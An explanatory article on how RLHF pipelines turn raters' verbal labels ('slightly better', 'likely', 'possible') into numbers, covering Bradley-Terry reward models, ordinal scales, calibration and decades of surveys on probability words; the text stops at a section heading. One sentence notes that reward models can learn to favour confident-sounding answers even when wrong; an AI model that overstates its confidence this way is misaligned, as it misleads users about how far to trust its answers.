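# Turning verbal probability and intensity words into numbers in human feedback for AI

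## What does it mean to turn a rater's word into a number?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a rule for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can recognize one when they read it. People often give their judgments in words, calling one answer "slightly better" than another, a summary "poor", or a claim "probably" right. Training requires numbers, so these words have to be converted into numbers first.

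Intensity words, such as "very", "slightly" or "severe", describe how strong a quality or a difference is. Probability words, such as "likely" or "almost certain", describe how likely something is. Neither kind specifies a number, so someone has to assign one.

### From judgments to a reward

A rater is a person who judges AI outputs for training or evaluation, and a model rater is a model that does the same job. Raters can give an absolute rating, which scores one response on its own. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale, from "very poor" (1) to "excellent" (5). More often, raters make a pairwise comparison, in which they pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. A strength label records how much better the chosen response is. Developers can also ask raters how sure they are of their choice, as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*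 (2020), an early OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts.

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) warn that pairwise comparison tends to favor assertive or rhetorically striking responses, while absolute ratings keep more of the finer differences in opinion.

Raters can't read every answer a model will produce during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, showed people pairs of summaries and trained a reward model to predict which one they would choose. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Developers then train the main model to write responses that score highly.

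Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the reward gap, meaning the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and converts it into the chance that a rater prefers the first:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

| Reward gap | Chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring response | Training loss if the rater does prefer it |
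|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column shows the penalty that training minimizes, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. The penalty never reaches zero, but it shrinks by quickly diminishing amounts as the reward gap widens. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to the predicted preference rate, while widening it from 2 to 3 adds only 7. Equal steps in reward are therefore unequal steps in probability, so a number chosen for "slightly better" is ambiguous unless it is labeled as a reward gap or a probability.

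The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves them unchanged, so comparisons within prompts can't fix a common zero across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats Bradley-Terry as a local approximation, without claiming that human values are really scalar or logistic.

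The approximation implies that gaps add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues tested this in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), using 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The prediction failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their records against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Near-copies differ in only a few details, and voters seem to judge those details more decisively than the overall scores suggest. It is still a hypothesis that the same thing happens inside reward models, since the Arena scores a model across many prompts and a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

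### One label, from the rater to the loss

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected from paid raters. Each rater chose among six verdicts, such as "Response 2 is slightly better than Response 1". The verdicts were stored as numbers from −3, for "Response 1 is much better than Response 2", to +3, for the reverse. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

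A rater reads two responses and leans towards the second. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says the usual pipeline assumes that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. It argues that these assumptions hold to varying degrees, and that some answers come from raters who had no preference until the form required one. Those answers look the same in the data file as firm convictions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters work under instructions and time pressure and within a culture, so their labels aren't ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are.

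Next the rater has to choose a word. An impression can vary by small degrees, but the form offers only three strengths in each direction. Each rater therefore has a threshold where "slightly better" becomes "better", and a higher one for "much better". Pooling labels from many raters without adjustment assumes that these thresholds are the same for every rater on every prompt. Wang and colleagues had reason to question that assumption, because raters from one contractor gave strong verdicts more often than raters from another. The difference could reflect the contractors' habits or easier prompts.

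Each verdict is then given a numeric code, so "slightly better" becomes +1. The codes are harmless as labels, and six letters would work as well as −3 to +3. Problems start when the codes are used in arithmetic. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that agreed most closely, averaged their codes and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two raters said "slightly better" and one said "much better", the average of 1, 1 and 3 is 1.67, which rounds to 2. The stored verdict is then "better", which none of the three chose. That is a fair compromise only if "better" lies halfway between "slightly better" and "much better".

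The last step is to either include the code in the training loss or drop it. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to drop it and keep only which response the rater preferred. This avoids choosing a number for each word, but "slightly better" and "much better" then produce exactly the same term in the loss.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for developers to keep the strength of a preference. One is a margin, a number that the loss subtracts from the reward gap, so that a stronger preference requires a larger gap to reach the same loss. For a pair where the reward model already scores the winner 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 with no margin, 0.31 with a margin of +1 (the code for "slightly better") and 1.31 with a margin of +3 (the code for "much better"). Another way is to multiply the loss by the code, so that one "much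 better" counts as much as three "slightly betters".

The third way is a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. If a developer gives "much better" a target of 0.9, training pulls the reward gap towards 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. The rater described the size of a difference, but the developer is treating that as a statement about how often people would prefer the winner.

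Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these devices is based on a model of how people choose between strength words. The developer picks the numbers by hand. A developer can defend a hand-picked margin as an engineering setting if it improves the trained model, but the margin still doesn't measure what the rater meant.

### Order and distance

Measurement theory has long distinguished ordinal data from cardinal data. Ordinal data give only an order, in which "much better" ranks above "better" and "better" above "slightly better". Cardinal data also give the size of the differences, as measurements in dollars and kilograms do.

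Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why the distinction matters for training with an example of two candidate models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 on some scale of value. Model B has nicer style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins on more prompts, two to one, but A has the higher total value, 100 to 0.4. A record of wins alone doesn't contain the information a training procedure would need to choose between these two measures.

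Bradley-Terry doesn't fully solve this problem, because it infers the size of a preference from how many raters share it, and raters can agree on a difference that matters little. Whitfill and Slocum argue that nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake, so the typo and the medical error would end up with similar scores. They add that real datasets typically hold only one comparison of any given pair, which isn't enough to estimate a frequency. A reward model can partly overcome this second problem by learning from similar pairs, but that doesn't solve the first.

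Raters use strength labels to report how much better one answer is than another, but the numeric codes for those labels measure the size of the difference only if they are cardinal. Coding "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 assumes that the two steps between them are equal. Suppose two models each answer two prompts, and a rater compares every answer with the same baseline. If Model P earns "better" twice and Model Q earns "slightly better" once and "much better" once, both models total 4.

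| Values given to "slightly better", "better", "much better" | Average for P | Average for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

All three rows keep the words in order and fit the rater's answers equally well, but the models tie in the first row, Q wins in the second and P wins in the third. Choosing 1, 2, 3 assumes equal spacing, meaning that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is exactly as large as the step from "better" to "much better". Subtracting ratings relies on the same assumption as averaging them. Lambert illustrates the margin with a response rated 5 against one rated 2, for a margin of 3. On the five-point verbal scale, that makes the distance from "poor" to "excellent" equal to the distance from "very poor" to "good". Those distances may be equal, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

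Psychologists have worried for decades about treating ordered labels as evenly spaced numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out that a person may feel hardly any difference between "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" but a wide one between "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree". Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, make the same point about ratings of computer-generated text, where the step from "very disfluent" to "disfluent" may not equal the step from "slightly disfluent" to "slightly fluent". Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, warn that an analyst who treats the numbers assigned to the labels as true quantities cannot reliably detect the problem from that analysis alone.

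The alternative is to model the thresholds between answers. Bürkner and Vuorre use a survey on whether the government should fund stem-cell research, with answers from "definitely not fund" to "definitely fund". If opinions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and people answer "probably not fund" when their opinion falls between −1 and 1, then 68% of them will give that answer. If the upper threshold moves down to 0 while opinions stay the same, the share drops to 34%. A change in how people use the words can therefore be mistaken for a change in opinion.

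The question of distance between scores comes up again after the reward model is trained. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) note in *GOPO* that reward models learn mainly which response is better, while the training that follows relies on how large the scores are. They discarded the sizes, ranked the responses to each prompt and spaced the ranks evenly between +2 and −2. In tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a model rater preferred the results to those of the standard method at most points in training. The score sizes may therefore have done more harm than good in these tests, although even spacing is also a choice about how far apart to place the responses.

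### Calibration, and the second translation

People's words are turned into numbers for training, but language models use such words too. A model may answer a question and add "probably" or "I'm fairly sure". These hedges signal less than full certainty, and the reader has to work out how much to trust them.

The test here is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are correct. Suppose a model answers 50 questions, each with 80% confidence. It is well calibrated at that level if 40 of the answers are right, and overconfident if only 30 (60%) are. A single answer can't show whether the model is calibrated, because answers given with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. Calibration also doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that gets half its answers right and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence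 is little help in deciding which answers to believe.

When a model expresses its confidence with a word instead of a percentage, nobody can score its calibration without first deciding what number the word stands for. Suppose the model marks 50 answers as "likely" and 35 of them, or 70%, turn out to be correct. The model is well calibrated if "likely" means about 70%, but overconfident on the same answers if it means 85%.

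The two translations therefore need separate treatment. A pipeline that turns a rater's "slightly better" into +1 usually has no outside fact to check the number against. When a reader turns a model's "likely" into a probability, the model's answers can often be checked, but people disagree about what the word means. The two translations are connected in training. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes, a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model trained on that judgment can pass on the preference for confidence.

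## What numbers do people attach to "likely", "possible" and "unlikely"?

Researchers have asked people to put numbers on probability words since at least the 1960s. On average, people place "likely" at around 70% and "unlikely" at around 20%. But individual readers can be far from those averages, and some common words have no typical reading. In 1951, a group of American intelligence officials found that they had interpreted the probability wording in a sentence differently, even though they had all approved it.

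### A "serious possibility" of invasion

In March 1951, US intelligence officials issued an estimate that called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department planner later asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent's own figure was about a 65% chance of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance.

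Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ran from about 20% to about 80%, even though they had argued over the draft together. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series, so Kent began to wonder how often they had agreed on the wording of earlier estimates without agreeing on what it meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They started by choosing 11 phrases and attaching odds to each, but gave up because the distinctions were finer than either the evidence or the words could support. Next they started from the numbers and allowed only five levels:

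| Kent's term | Central value | Give or take | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 | 2–12% |

The scale has gaps. For example, no term covers 15%. The scale also isn't quite consistent about "unlikely". Kent lists it as a synonym for "probably not", which is 30% in the table, but a note to readers puts it at about 25%.

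The table was a proposal for how officials should use the words, and it was never officially adopted. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the precision was bogus. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully the writer chose the term.

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also written for the CIA, reports a survey of how officials understood such words. Answers came from 63 policy officers and from 240 intelligence analysts at the CIA, the State Department and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a value from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or marked it "Not Applicable". The policy officers answered a simplified version that left out many expressions. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of people came within 10 points of the most common answer.

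Sixteen expressions passed, including "probably", "likely" and "unlikely". "Possibly" failed because only 53% of analysts gave answers near the most common one, 50. "Serious possibility" did worse, at 49%, and the analysts' answers had two separate peaks, so the disagreement on Kent's board was not unusual.

Wark's test of agreement was fairly generous, because an analyst who read "likely" as 60% and another who read it as 80% would both count as agreeing on 70%. Policy officers, who read the reports, tended to give lower numbers than the analysts who wrote them. For "highly likely", the most common answer was 80% among policy officers and 90% among analysts.

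### Six decades of surveys

Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people to put numbers on 41 probability phrases and found the answers reasonably consistent. Wallsten and Budescu (1995) report in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* that Ruth Beyth-Marom, who studied political forecasters, sorted 19 terms into seven ranges in 1982 instead of giving each term its own number.

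Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, tabulated the average numbers that students, physicians, science writers and others gave for 52 expressions in 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study; the main exception was "possible". They thought the rest were consistent enough to serve as the basis for a standard code.

Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) were more cautious in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*. They combined 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018 and calculated averages for 35 expressions. For 29 of these, the studies differed by more than chance could easily explain. Such differences can still be modest in size, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Mosteller and Youtz, but it does show that a pooled average depends on which studies are included. "Impossible" averaged 7%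 in this analysis and 1% in the earlier one. Nobody can answer below zero, so every stray answer raises the average.

The largest open dataset comes from a more recent online quiz run by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. More than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order, and also compared phrases in pairs (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated summary figures from 5,174 of these respondents. The table below compares some of these figures with the answers of Wark's analysts, who saw slightly different wording for a few phrases, such as "probably" instead of "probable".

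| Phrase | Intelligence analysts, 1960s: most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Online quiz, 2026: median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 90 | 99% | 95 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80% | 90 | 75–95 |
| Probable | 75 | 90% | 75 | 60–85 |
| Likely | 70 | 83% | 75 | 60–85 |
| Better than even | 60 | 78% | 60 | 51–65 |
| Realistic possibility | not asked | not asked | 60 | 25–80 |
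| Might | 50 | 66% | 40 | 15–60 |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 40 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 5–30 |
| Slight chance | 10 | 77% | 10 | 5–25 |

The typical values have hardly changed in about sixty years, even though the two groups had little in common. Only "might" and "could" shifted by more than 5 points. The smaller differences may just be due to rounding. Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the quiz answers were multiples of 10 and almost a third ended in a 5.

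The quiz takers were volunteers, and most were well-educated native English speakers from Britain or the United States. Paid raters from many countries might give different numbers. Within the quiz, however, background explained little of the disagreement, most of which was between people with similar backgrounds. For example, Americans gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as Britons did, which would turn a 70 into a 72.

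Ott, in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, surveyed 131 American-trained physicians about 27 words and concluded that doctors misunderstand such words over 90% of the time. The physicians' most common answer for "unlikely" was 10%, and 77% of them gave something else. But Ott counted a doctor who answered 15% as disagreeing, while Wark would have counted the same doctor as part of a consensus. How much people seem to disagree depends a good deal on how close two answers must be to count as the same, so for most purposes the range of answers is more informative than either study's conclusion.

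### Why the answers spread

A range such as 60–85 for "likely" has more than one cause. Different people give the word different numbers, and the same person may give it a different number on another day. Even on a single day, the word may cover a range of probabilities for that person.

People differ first in the words they choose. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases for the chances on 11 spinners, which are wheels of chance divided into sectors.

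The evidence is less settled on whether individuals are consistent over time. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews that found people fairly consistent with themselves, so one reader might always take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. It also cites studies that dispute this. Kucharski's quiz tested consistency by asking everyone to compare the same pair of phrases at the start and again at the end, with the order reversed. Some people contradicted their earlier answer. Others said that one phrase conveyed a higher probability than another and then gave it a lower number.

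People can give inconsistent answers without having changed their minds. If "likely" covers everything from 60% to 80% for a rater, they could call a 65% chance "likely" on Monday and a 75% chance "likely" on Tuesday and still mean the same thing by the word. Wallsten and Budescu warn that asking for one number on two occasions can't separate this vagueness from error.

A better way to measure vagueness is to ask each person for the lowest and highest probability that a word could describe. When researchers did this, the typical person gave a range about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and more than 50 points wide for "possible". Ott's physicians could answer with a number or a range, and 30% of their answers were ranges.

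A developer who converts raters' words into training labels can learn how each rater uses a word, and can average out day-to-day changes by asking again. Neither step removes vagueness, because the rater never had a single number in mind.

### Drawing the meaning of a word as a curve

*Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) represents the vague meaning of a word with a curve called a membership function. For every probability from 0 to 1, the curve gives a score for how well the word fits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

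To find one person's curve for "likely", the researchers showed that person two spinners at a time. One might have a 70% chance of landing on red and the other a 90% chance. The person said which spinner's chance "likely" described better, and by how much. From many such comparisons, the researchers placed all the probabilities on a single scale of how well "likely" described them. The curves also predicted people's judgments in a different task, where they saw one spinner and judged which of two words suited it better.

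Here is an invented curve for one rater's "likely":

| Probability | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

For this rater, 70% is a perfect example of "likely", 90% is a weak one, and 40% isn't "likely" at all. Each score measures how well the word fits for this one person. The scores aren't probabilities and don't need to add up to 1. The 0.4 under 90% doesn't mean that 40% of people would call a 90% chance "likely", or that the rater would do so 40% of the time.

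If a training pipeline needs a single number, there are at least two reasonable ways to get one from the curve. The simplest is to take the peak, which is 70%. The other is to average the probabilities, weighting each by its score:

(50 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.6 + 70 × 1.0 + 80 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.4) / (0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.4) = 216 / 3.0 = 72%

The average is higher than the peak because the curve falls more slowly on the right. The same weights give a standard deviation of about 11 points, which measures how vague the word is for this rater. A developer could also keep a range, either 60–80% for scores of at least 0.6 or 50–90% for all scores above zero.

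Real curves differ between people in shape as well as position. Wallsten and Budescu report that 67% of the curves for "unlikely" had a single peak, while 25% kept rising as the probability fell towards zero. Two people could therefore agree on how well "unlikely" describes a 20% chance but disagree about 1%. Someone whose curve peaks at 20% may feel that the word is too weak for a 1% chance, while someone whose curve keeps rising would consider 1% an excellent example. Some of these rising curves may have peaked too close to zero for the experiment to detect.

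Few words produced narrow curves, and those that did were mostly terms such as "toss-up" that name a specific value.

The general findings don't seem to depend on this method. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people for the best number for each word, the range of numbers it could cover, and the words that would suit a given number. The results were highly consistent across the three tasks.

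### "Possible" has two meanings

"Possible" caused problems in nearly all of these studies. Kent attributes this to people using the word in two senses. In one sense, it means only that the probability is above zero, as when we say it is possible that any horse in a ten-horse race will win, "even the one with three legs". But in ordinary speech, people often rank "possible" below "probable" and use it for a low chance, perhaps anything under 20%, 30% or 40%.

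*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares language models with the norms from Mosteller and Youtz, where "possible" averages about 37%. The paper describes the human answers behind that average as clustering near zero and near 50%, which fits the idea of a split. If three people in ten answered 5% and the other seven answered 50%, for example, the average would be 36.5%, which doesn't describe either group.

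Other sources also give averages close to 37% for "possible", but similar averages do not show that people agree on what the word means. Ott's physicians averaged 35%, although their most common answer was 50%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 42%, from studies in which people used the word for, or read it as, anything between 17% and 89%.

Even an answer of 50 could mean either an even chance or that the person has no idea. Wark's survey made this ambiguity worse by recording any range as its midpoint. It would have recorded Kent's range for "possible", 10 to 90, as 50.

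Kent's solution was to ban adjectives in front of "possible" and "possibility", and the quiz results suggest why. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of all 19 phrases. According to Kucharski, the UK officially defines it as a 40–50% chance, but the middle 80% of quiz answers ran from 25% to 80%. The median was 60%, the same as for "better than even", and the means were within about a percentage point of each other. The two phrases would therefore look nearly synonymous in a table of averages, even though quiz takers agreed much more about "better than even", for which the middle 80% of answers ran from 51% to 65%.

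The same thing can happen with ratings of AI answers. If several raters call a claim "possibly correct" and a developer records 0.4 each time, the labels will look consistent, but some raters may have meant that the claim was probably wrong, and others may have meant that they couldn't tell.

### "Likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100

Petridis and colleagues calculate that in the Mosteller and Youtz norms, the average percentages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85, so the two words aren't mirror images in the way that 70% and 30% are. The total is 84 for "probable" and "improbable", and 93 for "very likely" and "very unlikely".

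Other surveys found the same pattern. Lichtenstein and Newman's participants put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, which add up to 90%, a gap of 10 points from 100%. In Kucharski's quiz, the gap was 8 points for "likely" and "unlikely" and 15 for "probable" and "improbable". The averages in *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* give gaps of 12 and 21 points for the same two pairs. Reagan and colleagues found that negative expressions are generally further from 50% than their positive counterparts, except in phrases containing "chance".

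Mosteller and Youtz's rule of thumb accounts for much of this. Adding "very" or a negative such as "un-" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, it is 30 points from the top, so "very likely" should be 15 points from the top, at 85%, and "unlikely" should be 15 points from the bottom, at 15%. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85, which is 15 short of 100. Halving again puts "very unlikely" at 7.5%, so the "very" pair adds up to 92.5, which is 7.5 short. These shortfalls nearly match the gaps of 15 and 7 points in the norms.

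The gap means two logically equivalent statements can produce different labels. Suppose one rater says an answer is "unlikely to be right" and another says it is "likely to be wrong". In the average readings from Kucharski's quiz, the first statement means a 19% chance that the answer is right. The second means a 73% chance that it is wrong, and so a 27% chance that it is right. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that official scales are typically symmetrical, so they don't usually allow for this difference.

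Negative wording may also make people's numerical translations less precise, whether or not the average changes. Petridis and colleagues report that Smithson and colleagues found this, and that Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, saw the same pattern in an experiment with 924 participants. One proposed explanation is that people find it harder to judge the chances of things that don't happen.

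In Kucharski's quiz, answers for "unlikely" varied only slightly more than answers for "likely". The standard deviations were 11.3 and 10.3 points, and the middle 80% of answers covered 25 points for both. "Highly unlikely" had a larger standard deviation than "highly likely", but misreading may explain some of that. Kucharski's analysis drops extreme answers partly because some people may have read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". The median for "highly unlikely" is 5, so a few answers near 90 can greatly increase its standard deviation.

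The middle 80% of answers ran from 60% to 85% for "likely" and from 5% to 30% for "unlikely". Both ranges span 25 percentage points, but the top of the range is about 1.4 times the bottom for "likely" and six times the bottom for "unlikely". If raters are judging whether an AI answer could lead to serious harm, a sixfold difference in the chance of harm may matter a great deal.

### The order is steadier than the numbers

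People agree much more on the order of probability words than on their values. Vogel and colleagues cite a study of 23 expressions in British, Greek and Malaysian samples. The order was relatively stable across the three groups, but the numbers people assigned to the expressions differed considerably.

Dhami and Wallsten found something similar among individuals. Their participants used very different sets of phrases, but phrases with the same rank in two people's lists had similar meanings. For example, one person's second-strongest phrase might be "very probable" and another's "a good bet", and both would mean about the same probability.

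The values can also be stable when the group and the question stay the same. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other professionals gave almost identical median values to expressions about a patient's symptoms. But the values can change with the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters read "likely" as 50% or less when it described the chance of triggering an avalanche.

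The ranking of words with similar meanings is also inconsistent. When Kucharski asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability, people split almost evenly. "Probable" scored slightly above "likely" among Wark's analysts, but "likely" had a slightly higher mean in the quiz. Reagan and colleagues treat the two words as synonyms.

Probability words are therefore fairly reliable for ranking probabilities, as long as the words aren't too close in meaning. Converting them to numbers requires choosing whose reading to use, and that choice can determine whether a model that says "likely" counts as well calibrated. Readings of "likely" as 70% and as 85% both fall within the middle 80% of answers in Kucharski's quiz, so we can't tell from ordinary usage which one is right.

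## Why does the same probability word change its value with the statement and the reader?

Most surveys of probability words show people a word alone or in a bare phrase. In ordinary use, the word describes the chance of a particular event, and people interpret it partly by what they know about that event. They give the word a higher number if the event is common or would be very bad. The number also depends on the phrasing and the reader's language.

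### Common events and rare ones

An event's base rate is how often it generally happens. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* (Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox, 1986) reports two experiments on how it affects the meaning of such words. In the first, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical situations. In the second, students interpreted forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate, as judged by a separate group. The values people gave to words at or above the middle of the scale, such as "possible" and "usually", rose strongly with the base rate, while the values for words below the middle, such as "rarely", changed much less.

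The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. As an invented example, suppose a reader takes "likely" on its own to mean 70% and gives the word twice as much weight as the base rate. The reader would then interpret "likely" as (70 + 70 + 10) / 3 = 50% for an event that happens 10% of the time, and as about 73% for one that happens 80% of the time.

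Readers can reasonably use an event's base rate to interpret a vague word, since it helps show which part of the word's range the speaker has in mind. But a forecaster who calls snow "likely" in April has presumably already allowed for the fact that April snow is rare, so a reader who lowers the number for the same reason is counting the base rate twice.

Context can even affect how people interpret a numeric probability. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, gave people experts' numeric forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. The ratings depended on the context, partly because some events seemed more typical of their setting than others. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe an experiment of this kind about the risk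 of catching malaria on a trip. People who read about a trip to Calcutta later remembered a higher numeric probability than people who read about one to Honolulu.

### Mild events and grave ones

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that the severity of an event, as well as its base rate, affects how people interpret a probability word. In one of their experiments, which Patt and Schrag summarize, people imagined a doctor using the same phrase, such as "slight chance", about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, then estimated the probability the doctor had in mind. Weber and Hilton also found strong context effects that neither severity nor base rate explained, so a correction for those two alone would be incomplete.

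The effect of severity is hard to isolate because grave illnesses are often rarer than mild ones, and rarity lowers the number people assign to a probability word. Ulmer and colleagues cite several studies, including Harris and Corner's 2011 work on environmental risks, that controlled for base rates and still found higher numbers for more severe events. Patt and Schrag had reported lower numbers for more severe events, a result that Harris and Corner dispute.

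*Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) held the base rate steady by comparing two conditions, insomnia and deafness, that were about equally common in France. It asked 810 people to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" develop each one soon. They rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, which gave a membership curve for each person and condition. On average, the curves peaked at 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness. This 8-point gap is small relative to the differences between people, at 0.23 standard deviations. The analysis excluded 131 people who considered insomnia the worse news.

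### Tact or the cost of being wrong?

One of the two main explanations for the severity effect, proposed by Bonnefon and Villejoubert, is politeness. People often use probability words to soften bad news or criticism. A friend who says that your bad breath is "possibly" why people avoid you is probably fairly sure of it. Listeners know this, so they take the word to mean a higher probability when they suspect tact, and they suspect it more when the news is worse.

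The other explanation is that underestimating a grave danger usually does more harm than overestimating it, so a cautious reader picks a number towards the higher end of the word's range. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the speaker is being polite.

To test the politeness account, Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked every participant whether the doctor had said "possible" out of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

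| Reader's explanation | Average peak for insomnia | Average peak for deafness |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 57% (669 people) | 55% (324 people) |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% (141 people) | 74% (486 people) |
| Everyone | 59% | 67% |

Within each row, severity makes little difference. The overall gap arises because more people saw tact in the deafness news (60%) than in the insomnia news (17%). If only 17% had seen tact in both cases, the average for deafness would have been about 58%, and the gap would have disappeared. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure both times, the averages were 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness, whereas the cost account predicts a higher number for deafness in this group too.

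This is good evidence for politeness, but people chose their explanation after giving their ratings. Someone might have given deafness a high number for another reason and only then decided that the doctor was being tactful.

Asymmetric loss, the idea that underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it, explains judgments better than politeness does when there is no speaker. In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (2009), Harris, Corner and Hahn showed people the chance of an event directly, so there was no wording to interpret. People still judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad, which politeness can't explain. The two explanations are compatible, and each seems to account for cases that the other doesn't. Politeness fits bad news that one person gives another, while asymmetric loss could affect any judgment about a danger.

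### Do speakers really soften their words?

The politeness account assumes that speakers do what listeners suspect them of doing. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, tested this on 132 American online workers. The workers had to warn a friend that a newly bought used car might break down and that the friend's shares might lose value, each with a 50% chance. They chose from seven phrases, running from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", and then gave their reason.

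About 42% of the reasons for choosing a phrase involved tact or self-protection. For the car, 51% of the people who were trying to be tactful chose a phrase below "evenly probable", compared with 14% of those who only wanted to convey the probability. For the shares, the figures were 26% and 6%. Among people who were being cautious in case they turned out to be wrong, 42% also understated the risk for the car and 47% did so for the shares. But another 42% of the cautious speakers overstated the risk for the car, so caution doesn't always lead people to understate a risk.

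These speakers reported their own reasons, which leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, had instead assigned the reasons by asking people to be informative, tactful or cautious. The tactful and cautious speakers communicated lower probabilities than the informative ones.

Listeners are often right to suspect that a speaker is softening bad news, but they can't tell which speakers are doing it. If a doctor means "possibly" literally and the patient takes it as tact, the patient will overestimate the risk.

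### "A chance" and "doubtful"

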